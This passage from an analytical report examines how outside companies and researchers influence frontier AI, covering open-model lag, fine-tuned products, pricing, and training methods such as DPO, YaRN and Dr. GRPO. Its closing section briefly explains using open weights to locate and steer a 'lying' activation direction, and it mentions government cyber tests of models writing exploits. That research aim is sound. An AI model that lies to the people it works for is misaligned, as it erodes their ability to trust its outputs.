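Bridgewater then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. It first bought labels from outside contractors, but many were wrong. To avoid paying investors to check every label, the team trained a model on the flawed labels, tested it on the same documents, and had an investor decide only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. The final model scored 84.7% on documents held back from training, compared with 78.2% for the best closed model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT-5.5. Bridgewater's model made 29.8% fewer errors, and each task cost 13.8 times less to run.

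Bridgewater ran this evaluation itself and published it with Thinking Machines, whose training service it had used. "Accuracy" here means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, so the result doesn't show that the model is better at analysing markets than GPT-5.5. Bridgewater trained Qwen but only prompted the closed models. Fine-tuning a closed model on the same labels might have worked as well, but Bridgewater doesn't report trying it. The experiment is good evidence that private labels are valuable, and weaker evidence that a firm needs open weights to benefit from them.

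### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon a general model catches up with a specialist depends partly on how far behind the specialist started. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged the frontier by finding the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher.

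Epoch also measured the gap on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and found an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average gap at three months and about 7 points, so open models had, if anything, fallen slightly further behind.

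By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the gap between open and closed models narrowing, though only on cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

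Results since then depend heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but scored 51, compared with 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came within three points of Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on writing software exploits.

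Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are, since developers can tune for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from the hosting companies the testers chose, which can serve slightly degraded copies of open models. Epoch adds that closed developers don't always release their best models. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on public tests, but the true lag is probably longer.

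### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 1.17 points a month, which is close to its recent pace. A company starts from an open model four months behind the frontier, and its training puts the product 3 points ahead of the best closed model on the work it was built for.

starting deficit = 14 × 4/12 = 4.7 points

duration of the lead = 3 ÷ (14/12) = 2.6 months

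The training has to add 7.7 points to achieve even this, or 11 if the starting gap is the 8 points Epoch measured. The first number is lower because it is based on the four-month lag, under which an open model has caught up once it is not significantly worse. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the lag under Epoch's stricter rule.

Training time also shortens the lead. If a product would have been 3 points ahead when training began, and training takes two months, the frontier gains 2.3 points in that time. The remaining 0.7-point lead lasts about 17 days.

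These figures assume steady progress, but the frontier advances in jumps, so a product might lose its lead the next day or keep it for half a year. Frontier developers don't hold leads for long either. The technology analyst Evans (2026) observed in July that the top companies had been overtaking one another every month or two since early 2025.

The calculation works best for a product that competes on general ability. A specialised product competes only on its own task, where general models may be improving much more slowly. Bridgewater's model led by 6.5 points of accuracy on six tasks. That lead would last less than six months if closed models gained 14 points a year on those tasks, but six and a half years if they gained one point a year. Bridgewater found that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate, which suggests slow progress, though this is only one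 comparison.

Slow progress makes sense here because "the right answers were never public", to quote the rest of the title of The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. Training a larger model on more of the internet still wouldn't teach it which small share offerings a Bridgewater investor considers too minor to read about. This protection is incomplete, because Bridgewater could include many past decisions in its prompt to a closed model, and a future model might learn more from them than today's do. The firm also relies on its investors' cooperation, and CMS asks whether employees will help train a tool they fear could replace them.

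Products can also last for reasons unrelated to test scores. Rogo, a $2 billion start-up that automates junior bankers' work, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. One banker told Semafor that even if OpenAI released something better, Rogo was already part of how the firm's employees worked. That advantage doesn't depend on open weights, though protecting privacy sometimes does. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* points out that a bank can run a small model on its own machines instead of sending customer data to an outside supplier. A more capable closed model doesn't remove that benefit unless the bank can run it on its own machines too.

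### What carries over to the next base model

A company can regain its lead by specialising the next open model when it comes out, if the training adds as much as it did before. The cost depends on what the company can reuse.

Harvey, for example, changed base models within months. After the Kimi K2.6 experiment, it worked with Fireworks AI to train Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning and named the result Tenet. According to Harvey, training used about 1,750 legal tasks with the same structure as its benchmark, each with an instruction, a client's documents and a checklist. Harvey can reuse these tasks with another base model, because any model can be given the same documents and scored with the same checklists. It also still used Kimi K2.6 as the judge that applied the checklists during training.

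Tenet passed nearly twice as many of the benchmark's held-out tasks as the base Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. It came second on Harvey's main benchmark, even though Harvey designed the test. It also beat the base model on two outside tests that Harvey hadn't used in training. On one of them, however, Harvey ran Tenet in its own scaffold, which alone raised the base model's score from the published 58.8% to 67.5%.

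The work still required a large training run. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or roughly 220,000 GPU-hours. That would cost $330,000 to $660,000 at the H100 prices that Denain and Wu use, but the newer B300 probably rents for more. The estimate also excludes the cost of human experts, several partner companies and Harvey's own engineers. A small company with outside funding could afford this, but few university groups could, especially if they had to repeat it with every new base model.

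The trained weights mostly don't carry over to a new base model. A LoRA adapter fits the matrices of one base model, and another model has different matrices, often of different sizes. TheWhiteBox's *The week of the open model* describes a system called PorTAL that generates an adapter for an unfamiliar base model with a little extra training and reportedly keeps 98% of the original adapter's performance. If this holds up on large models and difficult tasks, switching base models would become much cheaper.

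Knowledge stored in weights is especially hard to transfer to a new model. In another Harvey project, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the files of an invented law firm and stored that knowledge partly in its weights and partly in written notes. Harvey reports that this cut the cost of each query by 90% while keeping the model competitive with leading closed models. If the firm changed its base model, it could keep the notes but would have to repeat the training.

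Test cases may be the most durable asset because a firm can use them even if it stops training models. They show whether a new closed model has overtaken the firm's product, which helps the firm decide whether another round of training is worth paying for. Labels are less durable if the judgement behind them changes. For example, an investor's view of which news matters in 2026 may be out of date by 2028.

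### Who uses open models

A product that leads on a test affects the market only if people use it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of open-model use, analysed every download from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, which gave them access to internal records.

The study counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of all downloads on the site. Automated software keeps downloading some old models without anyone using them, so for many results the study counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

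By this measure, developers outside the top 20 increased their share from about 20% to more than 50%. The calculation credits downloads of an adapted model to the developer of its base model where the link is known, so re-uploads of slightly altered Meta models don't fully explain the rise. Companies' share fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%.

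Much of this change came from image generation. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people made LoRA adapters for particular artistic styles. Image generators accounted for 23% of downloads in 2025, compared with 20% for text generators. The claim that small actors can shape what people use looks fairly strong for image generation, but it is harder to apply to the large language models that frontier developers compete over.

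Concentration also began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, neither of which is a small actor, together accounted for 14% of the downloads of models from the last year of the data.

A further 22% of recent downloads went to three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models: lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community. They compress models or convert them into formats that run on ordinary computers. Longpre and colleagues compare these groups to cloud providers, which seems right. They affect which models people can practically run, but an effective conversion leaves a model's behaviour almost unchanged. A compressed version of R1, for example, still has the abilities and tendencies that DeepSeek chose.

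Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a hosting company can serve a million people from one download and a student can download ten models without opening any of them. Models downloaded in 2025 averaged 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, so most downloads were of models far too small to replace Claude or GPT.

Open models had a much smaller role in 2025 when measured by usage of paid services. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Those figures imply that customers paid nearly five times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones ((95 ÷ 80) ÷ (5 ÷ 20) = 4.75), so they evidently weren't choosing on price alone. TheWhiteBox thinks many of them don't yet know how to build systems around open models. Others may reasonably pay more for slightly better quality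 or for a supplier they can hold responsible.

By mid-2026, usage had shifted a long way towards Chinese models. According to a press report quoted on the blog DSHR (2026), they overtook American models for the first time in June on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and later accounted for more than 60% of usage there. Some Chinese models are closed, so this share isn't an exact measure of open-weight use. Longpre and colleagues also considered OpenRouter but rejected it as a measure because its users and selection of models were limited and its figures favoured models without an API elsewhere. For example, people who want only Claude can buy it from Anthropic and never appear in the data.

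Vercel's figures have a similar problem, but they cover spending as well as text. Anthropic kept most of the spending even after open models overtook closed ones in text volume. Customers seem to be moving large amounts of cheap, routine work to open models and keeping expensive work on closed ones.

### Whether open models have moved frontier prices

Economists would expect cheap substitutes to push prices down. In March 2025, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) predicted that competition would shrink AI companies' margins, though specialised models could still charge a premium. By July 2026, signs of this pressure were clear. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that open-weight use had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive" (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper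 models could cost as little as one-fiftieth as much for routine work.

OpenAI's large price cut the same month fits this timing, but the company has not linked it to open models. Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have charged the same for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4.5, since a test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either model at the prices AISI used. GPT-5.4 cost Bridgewater more than GPT-5.2 had. Companies also cut prices when their own costs fall or when another frontier developer undercuts them. Open models have probably put some pressure on frontier prices, but nobody has separated their effect from these other causes.

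The price per token can also exaggerate the saving, because a cheaper model may need more tokens for the same job. AISI's 100-million-token test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 71 times less than with Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, or about 45 times less. GLM-5.2's cost advantage over Opus 4.6 instead grew from 1.8 times on the long test to 2.5 times per solved task. Buyers therefore need to measure the cost of finished work, including the cost of fixing failures.

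Reinforcement learning can target this cost directly. Harvey rewarded Tenet for using fewer tokens at the same quality. *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, by Fireworks AI, reports that Tenet cost $5.92 per task, compared with $5.62 for the unmodified Kimi K3. Tenet completed nearly twice as many tasks, so the cost per completed task fell by almost half.

Low prices are mainly due to the companies that make the base models. On Harvey's 100 tasks, Kimi K2.6 cost $75 before tuning and $84 after, so nearly all of the saving compared with Opus came from Moonshot's model and the price of running it. Bridgewater likewise attributes its lower running costs to the model's smaller size, which Alibaba chose. Alibaba backs Moonshot, and both companies have far more money than any small actor.

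Adapters can still affect whether a customer switches. Suppose a law firm needs a system that passes at least 14 tasks out of 100. An open model that passes 11 gives Anthropic no reason to reduce its price for that firm, but a tuned version that passes 15 does. Adaptation makes an existing cheap model acceptable to more buyers, and the threat of losing those buyers puts pressure on prices. How much business has moved for this reason is unknown, and most of the shift towards open models in 2026 could have happened with unmodified ones.

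Closed developers can also earn money from products built mainly on open models. In the Fireworks AI test, GLM 5.1 could call Claude Opus 4.7 for advice on uncertain steps, and did so less than once per task on average. Adding Opus as an adviser raised the number of tasks passed from 12 to 18 and the cost from $121 to $368. This was still much cheaper than using Opus for everything, so Anthropic would keep the customer but lose most of its income from the work.

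### When a larger company buys the product

A product can also influence a frontier developer by making the company behind it worth buying. SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer SpaceXAI, bought Cursor in 2026. Cursor's work with SpaceXAI on a model much larger than Composer counts as uptake because it is a documented case of an outside company changing what a frontier developer builds. However, Cursor had spent tens of millions of dollars on training, so it was not a typical small actor.

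The purchase also ended Cursor's independence. As a separate company, it could choose among competing models and had no frontier developer's interests to protect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models because of the acquisition. A company that relies on a closed API can lose a supplier when its ownership changes. Moonshot, by contrast, couldn't remove the copies of Kimi K2.5 that Cursor already held.

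Harvey is in an uncomfortable position even though it hasn't sold itself. OpenAI is one of its investors, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have supplied the models behind its product for years. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes the new model, Tenet, as an attempt to depend less on its own backer, since Harvey pays a rival for every request it sends to those companies. Harvey, valued at $15.5 billion, can afford to train an alternative, but a smaller company with the same suppliers might have to accept their terms.

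Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, also in 2026, affects many more people, because small actors use the site to find base models and publish their own. Hugging Face didn't need to train a frontier model to become the main place to share models, so it is one of the clearest cases of a smaller company shaping how people use AI. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers train on and releases its own open-weight models, so as the site's owner it will have a commercial interest in which models the site promotes.

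## Small-scale research methods that frontier developers adopt

An outsider can change how a frontier developer builds AI by publishing a research method that the developer uses to train its next model. The method only has to work, whereas a product also has to win customers and stay ahead of general models. Once the method is published, any developer can use it for free. Adoption is also fairly easy to document, because developers that publish technical reports usually name the methods they used.

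### What a new training method costs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how much compute researchers use to develop better training methods, in order to find out whether limits on compute would slow AI progress. The study catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, ranging from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, to ways of cleaning data and of spreading a training run over many chips.

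For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model in the original paper's experiments, including comparison runs. Barnett also recorded hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of the chips. The Transformer's inventors, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At $2 per H100-hour and 25% utilisation, that compute would now cost about $90.

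About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. In the study's appendix, 21 of the 36 innovations took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $4,500 today, or between $2,400 and $11,200 across Denain and Wu's range.

However, the innovations that needed little compute often needed a lot of hardware. Nine took negligible compute, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. But testing them can require many chips for a short time. One 2021 scheme for splitting a model across chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. Only 13 or 14 of the 36 innovations fall under both the compute and hardware limits.

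Costs are also rising. Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, that amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing performance per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost roughly doubles annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.2 million at the same rates. A large research institute might be able to afford that, but few university groups could.

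Barnett's figures cover only published successes, so they leave out failed experiments. They also exclude work after the first paper, although proving that a method works at scale can take more compute than inventing it. For example, OpenAI's technique for training a model to fill in the middle of a passage took about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP to develop, and DeepSeek's later validation of it took 8.6 × 10²². The study excludes post-training, and it can't cover closed models because their developers don't disclose enough. However, the figures may overstate the compute that some methods needed, because researchers with less of it would probably have used it more carefully.

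### Cheap methods from large companies

Barnett's appendix attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and seven to universities. Industry also produced 15 of the 21 cheap ones, so a low compute cost doesn't mean that a small actor invented something. The Transformer, for example, cost $90 in compute but came from Google, which could have spent far more.

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, found a similar pattern in slightly older models. They traced the innovations behind the ten largest language models publicly documented by June 2023. Google, OpenAI and Meta had produced most of these innovations, and Google's were the most widely adopted.

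If compute wasn't the main obstacle, outsiders may have contributed less because large companies hire many of the best researchers, and because those researchers know which problems are holding up the next big training run. Neither study tests these explanations. For a small actor with an idea for a useful method, a few thousand dollars of compute can be enough to develop it. Five methods show how this can happen and how widely the results spread.

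### DPO: preferences without reinforcement learning

Before 2023, developers usually trained chat models on people's preferences in two stages. They first trained a separate reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Then they used RL, typically PPO, to train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly, while penalizing it for drifting from the starting model. The second stage took a lot of compute because the chat model had to generate new replies throughout.

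Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a group at Stanford, found a way to skip both the reward model and the RL. They started from a known result about the second stage. Let r be the reward for a reply y, πref the starting model, and β the strength of the drift penalty. The best possible model then gives the reply a probability of

π(y) = πref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

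Z is a sum over every possible reply, so computing it is impractical. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(y) = β log[π(y) ÷ πref(y)] + β log Z

In the standard statistical model of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels out. What remains is a loss that needs only the probabilities of the preferred reply, y₊, and the rejected one, y₋:

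loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₊) ÷ πref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋) ÷ πref(y₋)])

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Training can therefore run on a fixed set of comparisons, much like ordinary fine-tuning.

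The group tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When judging summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's version over a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison of the two methods, human judges chose DPO 58% of the time.

The paper gives no total budget, but the runs were small. The dialogue experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 170,000 conversations. If each prompt and its two replies totaled 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs less than $10. But the group needed models whose weights it could change, and it used freely downloadable ones such as GPT-J and Pythia.

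Meta, one of the five frontier developers that Epoch counts, adopted DPO within about a year. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that it trained Llama 3 with DPO after also trying PPO. DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests. Meta modified the original method with changes from later papers to keep training stable.

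### YaRN: longer texts for an existing model

A language model needs information about how far apart tokens are. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which arranges some of the numbers for each token in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. If a model is trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest pairs complete only part of a turn during training. On longer texts, these pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions become much less accurate.

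An early fix squeezed all the positions into the familiar range, which slows every pair equally. But the model then has trouble distinguishing nearby tokens, because it relies on the fast pairs for that. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, slowed only the pairs that needed it. To make a model's context s times longer, their method works as follows:

1. For each pair, work out r, the number of turns it makes over the original training length.
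2. If r is above 32, leave the pair alone.
3. If r is below 1, slow the pair by a factor of s.
4. If r is in between, mix the original speed with the slowed one. The share of the original speed is (r − 1) ÷ 31.
5. Multiply all the rotated numbers by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, which makes the model's attention slightly more selective.
6. Fine-tune the model briefly on long texts.

Suppose YaRN extends a model's 4,096-token context window by a factor of 32. A pair that turns once every 63 tokens makes 65 turns over the original window, so YaRN leaves its speed unchanged. A pair that needs 40,000 tokens for one turn makes only a tenth of a turn, so YaRN slows it by a factor of 32.

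Of the four authors, one listed no institution and the others came from Nous Research, a small AI company, the volunteer research group EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. Earlier versions of the idea had appeared on Reddit under the names bloc97 and emozilla, which match two of the authors' email addresses. Extending the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 took 384 hours on A100 chips. At the price the DeepScaleR team paid, that would cost about $450, not counting the other models and experiments in the paper. The extended model did slightly worse on short texts, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 43.8 to 41.7.

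YaRN depended completely on open weights, because it modifies a model that someone else has already pretrained. Meta had paid for that pretraining.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek extended its model's context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000 using YaRN, a method that outside researchers, Peng and colleagues, had developed and shown to work. DeepSeek kept the thresholds of 1 and 32 that they had recommended for Llama, though its model has a different design. It had already used the same settings in DeepSeek-V2 and in a coding model, according to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024). The batch sizes and step counts in the V3 report imply about 126 billion tokens of extra training, roughly 50 times as many as Peng and colleagues used.

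OpenAI also used YaRN in the two open-weight models it released in August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites the paper. This is stronger evidence of uptake than DeepSeek's use, because Epoch doesn't count DeepSeek as a frontier developer. It doesn't show that OpenAI uses YaRN in its closed models.

Barnett's study covers DeepSeek-V3 but omits YaRN. It does list a related change to RoPE, which it credits to a Meta paper from September 2023. Peng and colleagues group that paper's method with the one bloc97 had already posted on Reddit. Meta's researchers may well have found it independently, but a count based on formal papers will tend to miss people who publish on forums.

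### Dr. GRPO: two corrections to a popular method

GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts in its group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that two of its divisions distort the training. The group worked at Sea AI Lab, which belongs to a large Singaporean internet company, and at two universities in Singapore. In GRPO, the push on each token of an attempt is proportional to

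(reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation × length of the attempt)

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps the top line and removes both terms from the bottom.

GRPO divides by answer length, so it penalises long wrong answers too lightly. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, GRPO pushes down each token of the longer answer only a tenth as hard. Over many rounds, training therefore favours longer wrong answers. Among right answers it favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger upward push.

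Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed, and one earns an extra 0.01 for tidy code. The rewards are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1, and their standard deviation is only 0.0043. The advantages are then 1.73 for the tidy attempt and −0.58 for the others, the same as if one attempt had succeeded and three had failed. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

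DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained by RL alone, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers read this as a sign of deepening thought. Liu and colleagues argue that the faulty division caused part of the increase. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original and corrected methods, accuracy was similar, but the corrected method produced much shorter wrong answers. They also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, including some that predated GRPO.

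The paper's main training run took 27 hours on eight A100s, which would cost about $250 at DeepScaleR's price. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, but the paper's argument for the correction relies more on the algebra and the shorter answers than on that score.

Liu and colleagues needed open weights for analysis as well as training. They ran DeepSeek's pretrained-only checkpoint and found that it already stopped to question its own work before any RL. Many researchers had believed that R1-Zero learned this behavior through RL. Outsiders can't run such a test on a closed model unless its developer gives them access to an early checkpoint.

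Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites Dr. GRPO and reports dropping both divisions. Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation for the reason given in the tidy-code example, that tiny differences in behaviour would get enormous weight when every attempt is equally correct. It also tried ignoring attempts that ran past the length limit, as another group had proposed, but saw no benefit at small scale and left the idea out.

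Cursor was well funded but not a frontier developer when it adopted Dr. GRPO. If the model it is training with SpaceXAI uses the same recipe, Dr. GRPO will also have reached the frontier.

### FlashAttention and Muon: methods that needed nobody's weights

Some methods concern how training is carried out and would work on any model of the right type. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, speeds up the step in which a model compares each token with the others. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this step produces a table of 67 million scores, and a model repeats the step many times in every layer. An ordinary program writes the table to the chip's main memory, reads it back and writes it again, and moving the numbers can take longer than the arithmetic.

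FlashAttention handles the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. The difficulty is that each score has to be divided by a total over its whole row, which the program doesn't know until it has seen every block. So it keeps a running maximum, m, and a running total, l, and corrects them after each block:

m′ = max(m, largest score in the block)

l′ = l × exp(m − m′) + sum of exp(score − m′) over the block

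It rescales the partial output in the same way. The final result is identical to the ordinary one apart from rounding, and the program never stores the full table.

Barnett lists FlashAttention as academic work and includes it among the innovations behind Llama 3. Barnett estimates that its experiments used about 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,400 at the usual rates. Small actors also benefit from it. Peng and colleagues, for example, trained YaRN with the second version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites a later extension by Dao and others for running models on long texts, though the citation doesn't show that DeepSeek used it.

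Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual one, AdamW, also began as cheap university work. It scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix W as a whole:

1. Keep a running average, M, of recent gradients for the matrix.
2. Split M into U × S × Vᵀ. U and V hold the directions in which M would change the matrix, and S holds the strength of each.
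3. Set all the strengths to 1 and take a step of size η: W ← W − η U Vᵀ.

A few strong directions usually dominate M, and step 3 gives the weak ones equal weight. In practice, the program replaces the exact split, which takes a lot of computation, with a handful of matrix multiplications that give nearly the same answer.

Muon grew out of a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model from scratch as fast as possible, with runs that cost a few dollars each. Because the model was small enough to train many times, the contestants didn't need anyone else's weights. Moonshot then used a version of Muon to pretrain Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model, after adding a safeguard to stop attention scores from growing out of control at that size. Cursor's Composer descends from Kimi K2, so it benefited from Muon indirectly, but Cursor used AdamW for its own continued pretraining.

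### When small results don't carry over

All five methods worked on larger models too, but they were selected in hindsight because they succeeded. There are good reasons to expect many small-scale results to fail on larger models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gains in training efficiency to changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch from older recurrent networks to the Transformer. A researcher who tests such a change on a small model will see only a small part of the gain it gives at large scale. Small groups can reliably measure changes that give the same modest gain at every size, but these add little to overall progress.

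This is a serious objection to the idea that cheap research drives the field, but it doesn't show that invention needs large budgets. By Barnett's count, the experiments that introduced the Transformer were among the cheapest in the catalogue. Measuring its value took much larger runs, which only a few companies could pay for. Small actors can therefore propose methods of either kind, but they mostly depend on richer organisations to discover which ones matter at scale.

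Small actors' results can also mislead because of the models they experiment on. Most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that RL improved a Qwen model's maths even when the rewards were random or wrong, while the same rewards did little for models from other families. A group that tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit it with a gain that almost any training would have produced.

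A few months earlier, Liu and colleagues had found related oddities in how Qwen models respond to templates, the fixed wording that researchers normally put around a question to tell a model to answer it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model averaged 38.2% on five maths tests with no template, 23.8% when first shown a few solved examples, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. If a team trains the model with that template, much of the apparent improvement comes from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on text that joined questions to their answers.

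Reinforcement learning improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model only minimally, but it improved the same model much more after extra pretraining on mathematics.

These findings weaken claims about how much RL adds more than they weaken the case for Dr. GRPO. The argument for removing GRPO's two divisions is mathematical and doesn't depend on Qwen, and Cursor applied the correction to a Moonshot model hundreds of times larger. YaRN likewise transferred from Llama to DeepSeek's architecture with the same thresholds. A result that has worked on two or three unrelated families of open models is much more likely to interest a frontier developer than one that has worked only on Qwen, and open weights make testing across families affordable.

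### Adoption and influence

Frontier developers probably take more from outside than the known cases show, because most of the known adopters are companies that released their weights along with a technical report. OpenAI's use of YaRN became public only because the company released gpt-oss.

However, a developer that adopts a published method might have done well without it. The table lists the alternatives that were available.

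| Method | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|
| DPO | PPO, which Meta tested and found more expensive and less effective |
| YaRN | Squeezing all positions equally, which Meta researchers and a blogger called kaiokendev proposed at about the same time |
| Dr. GRPO | An older method called RLOO, whose advantages are the same apart from a scaling factor |
| FlashAttention | A method that Google researchers published in December 2021, five months earlier, which also saved memory |
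| Muon | AdamW |

The case that a method changed what its adopter did is weakest for Dr. GRPO. Besides RLOO, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), published the same month, had already stopped dividing by the length of each attempt, though it still divided by the standard deviation. Cursor's engineers would very likely have found a version of the correction elsewhere. FlashAttention is a mixed case. Barnett also lists Google's earlier method among the innovations behind Llama 3, so the idea of avoiding the full table didn't depend on Dao's group, but the speed came from the group's work on fitting the computation to the chip's memory.

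DPO is the strongest example, because Meta compared it with the alternative and reported the result. Even DPO might have provided only a temporary gain, since the mathematical result it starts from was already known and somebody else could have rearranged the equation a year later. Outsiders usually contribute by making a method available sooner, but nobody has measured how many months any of these methods saved.

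A sceptic could accept all five cases but object that they affect AI's capability more than its direction. FlashAttention and Muon make training cheaper whatever the model is for. YaRN lets a model read longer documents, which opens up some uses, but DeepSeek decided what to do with the longer context. DPO comes closest to affecting direction, since it makes it cheaper to train a model towards somebody's preferences. But the preferences come from the data, and Meta trained Llama 3 on comparisons it had collected itself.

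Savings in compute also help the largest spenders most. A method that cut training costs by 10% would save $30 on a $300 project. If OpenAI spends about $25 billion on research and training compute in 2026, the same method could save it up to $2.5 billion, which it would probably spend on training larger models. Outsiders who publish such a method influence frontier development, but they may also make frontier models harder for themselves to match.

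## Tests and safety findings from outside the frontier laboratories

A test or a safety finding can change what a developer plans to do, while a cheaper way to train a model mostly helps it carry out existing plans. Once a company advertises its score on a test, its engineers have a reason to raise that score, and a published flaw gives them something to fix. Outsiders can produce either without training a model as capable as the developer's, but some kinds of research need more access than a paid interface gives.

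### What researchers can do with the weights

With the weights, researchers can change the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer as well as read them. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of thousands of these numbers, called activations. To study lying, for example, researchers could average the activations while the model lies, average them again while it tells the truth, and take the difference:

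v = average while lying − average while truthful

They can then add some multiple, s, of that difference to the model's activations, h, on a new question:

h′ = h + s × v

In steering experiments, if a positive s makes the model lie more and a negative s makes it lie less, v probably helps cause the lying.

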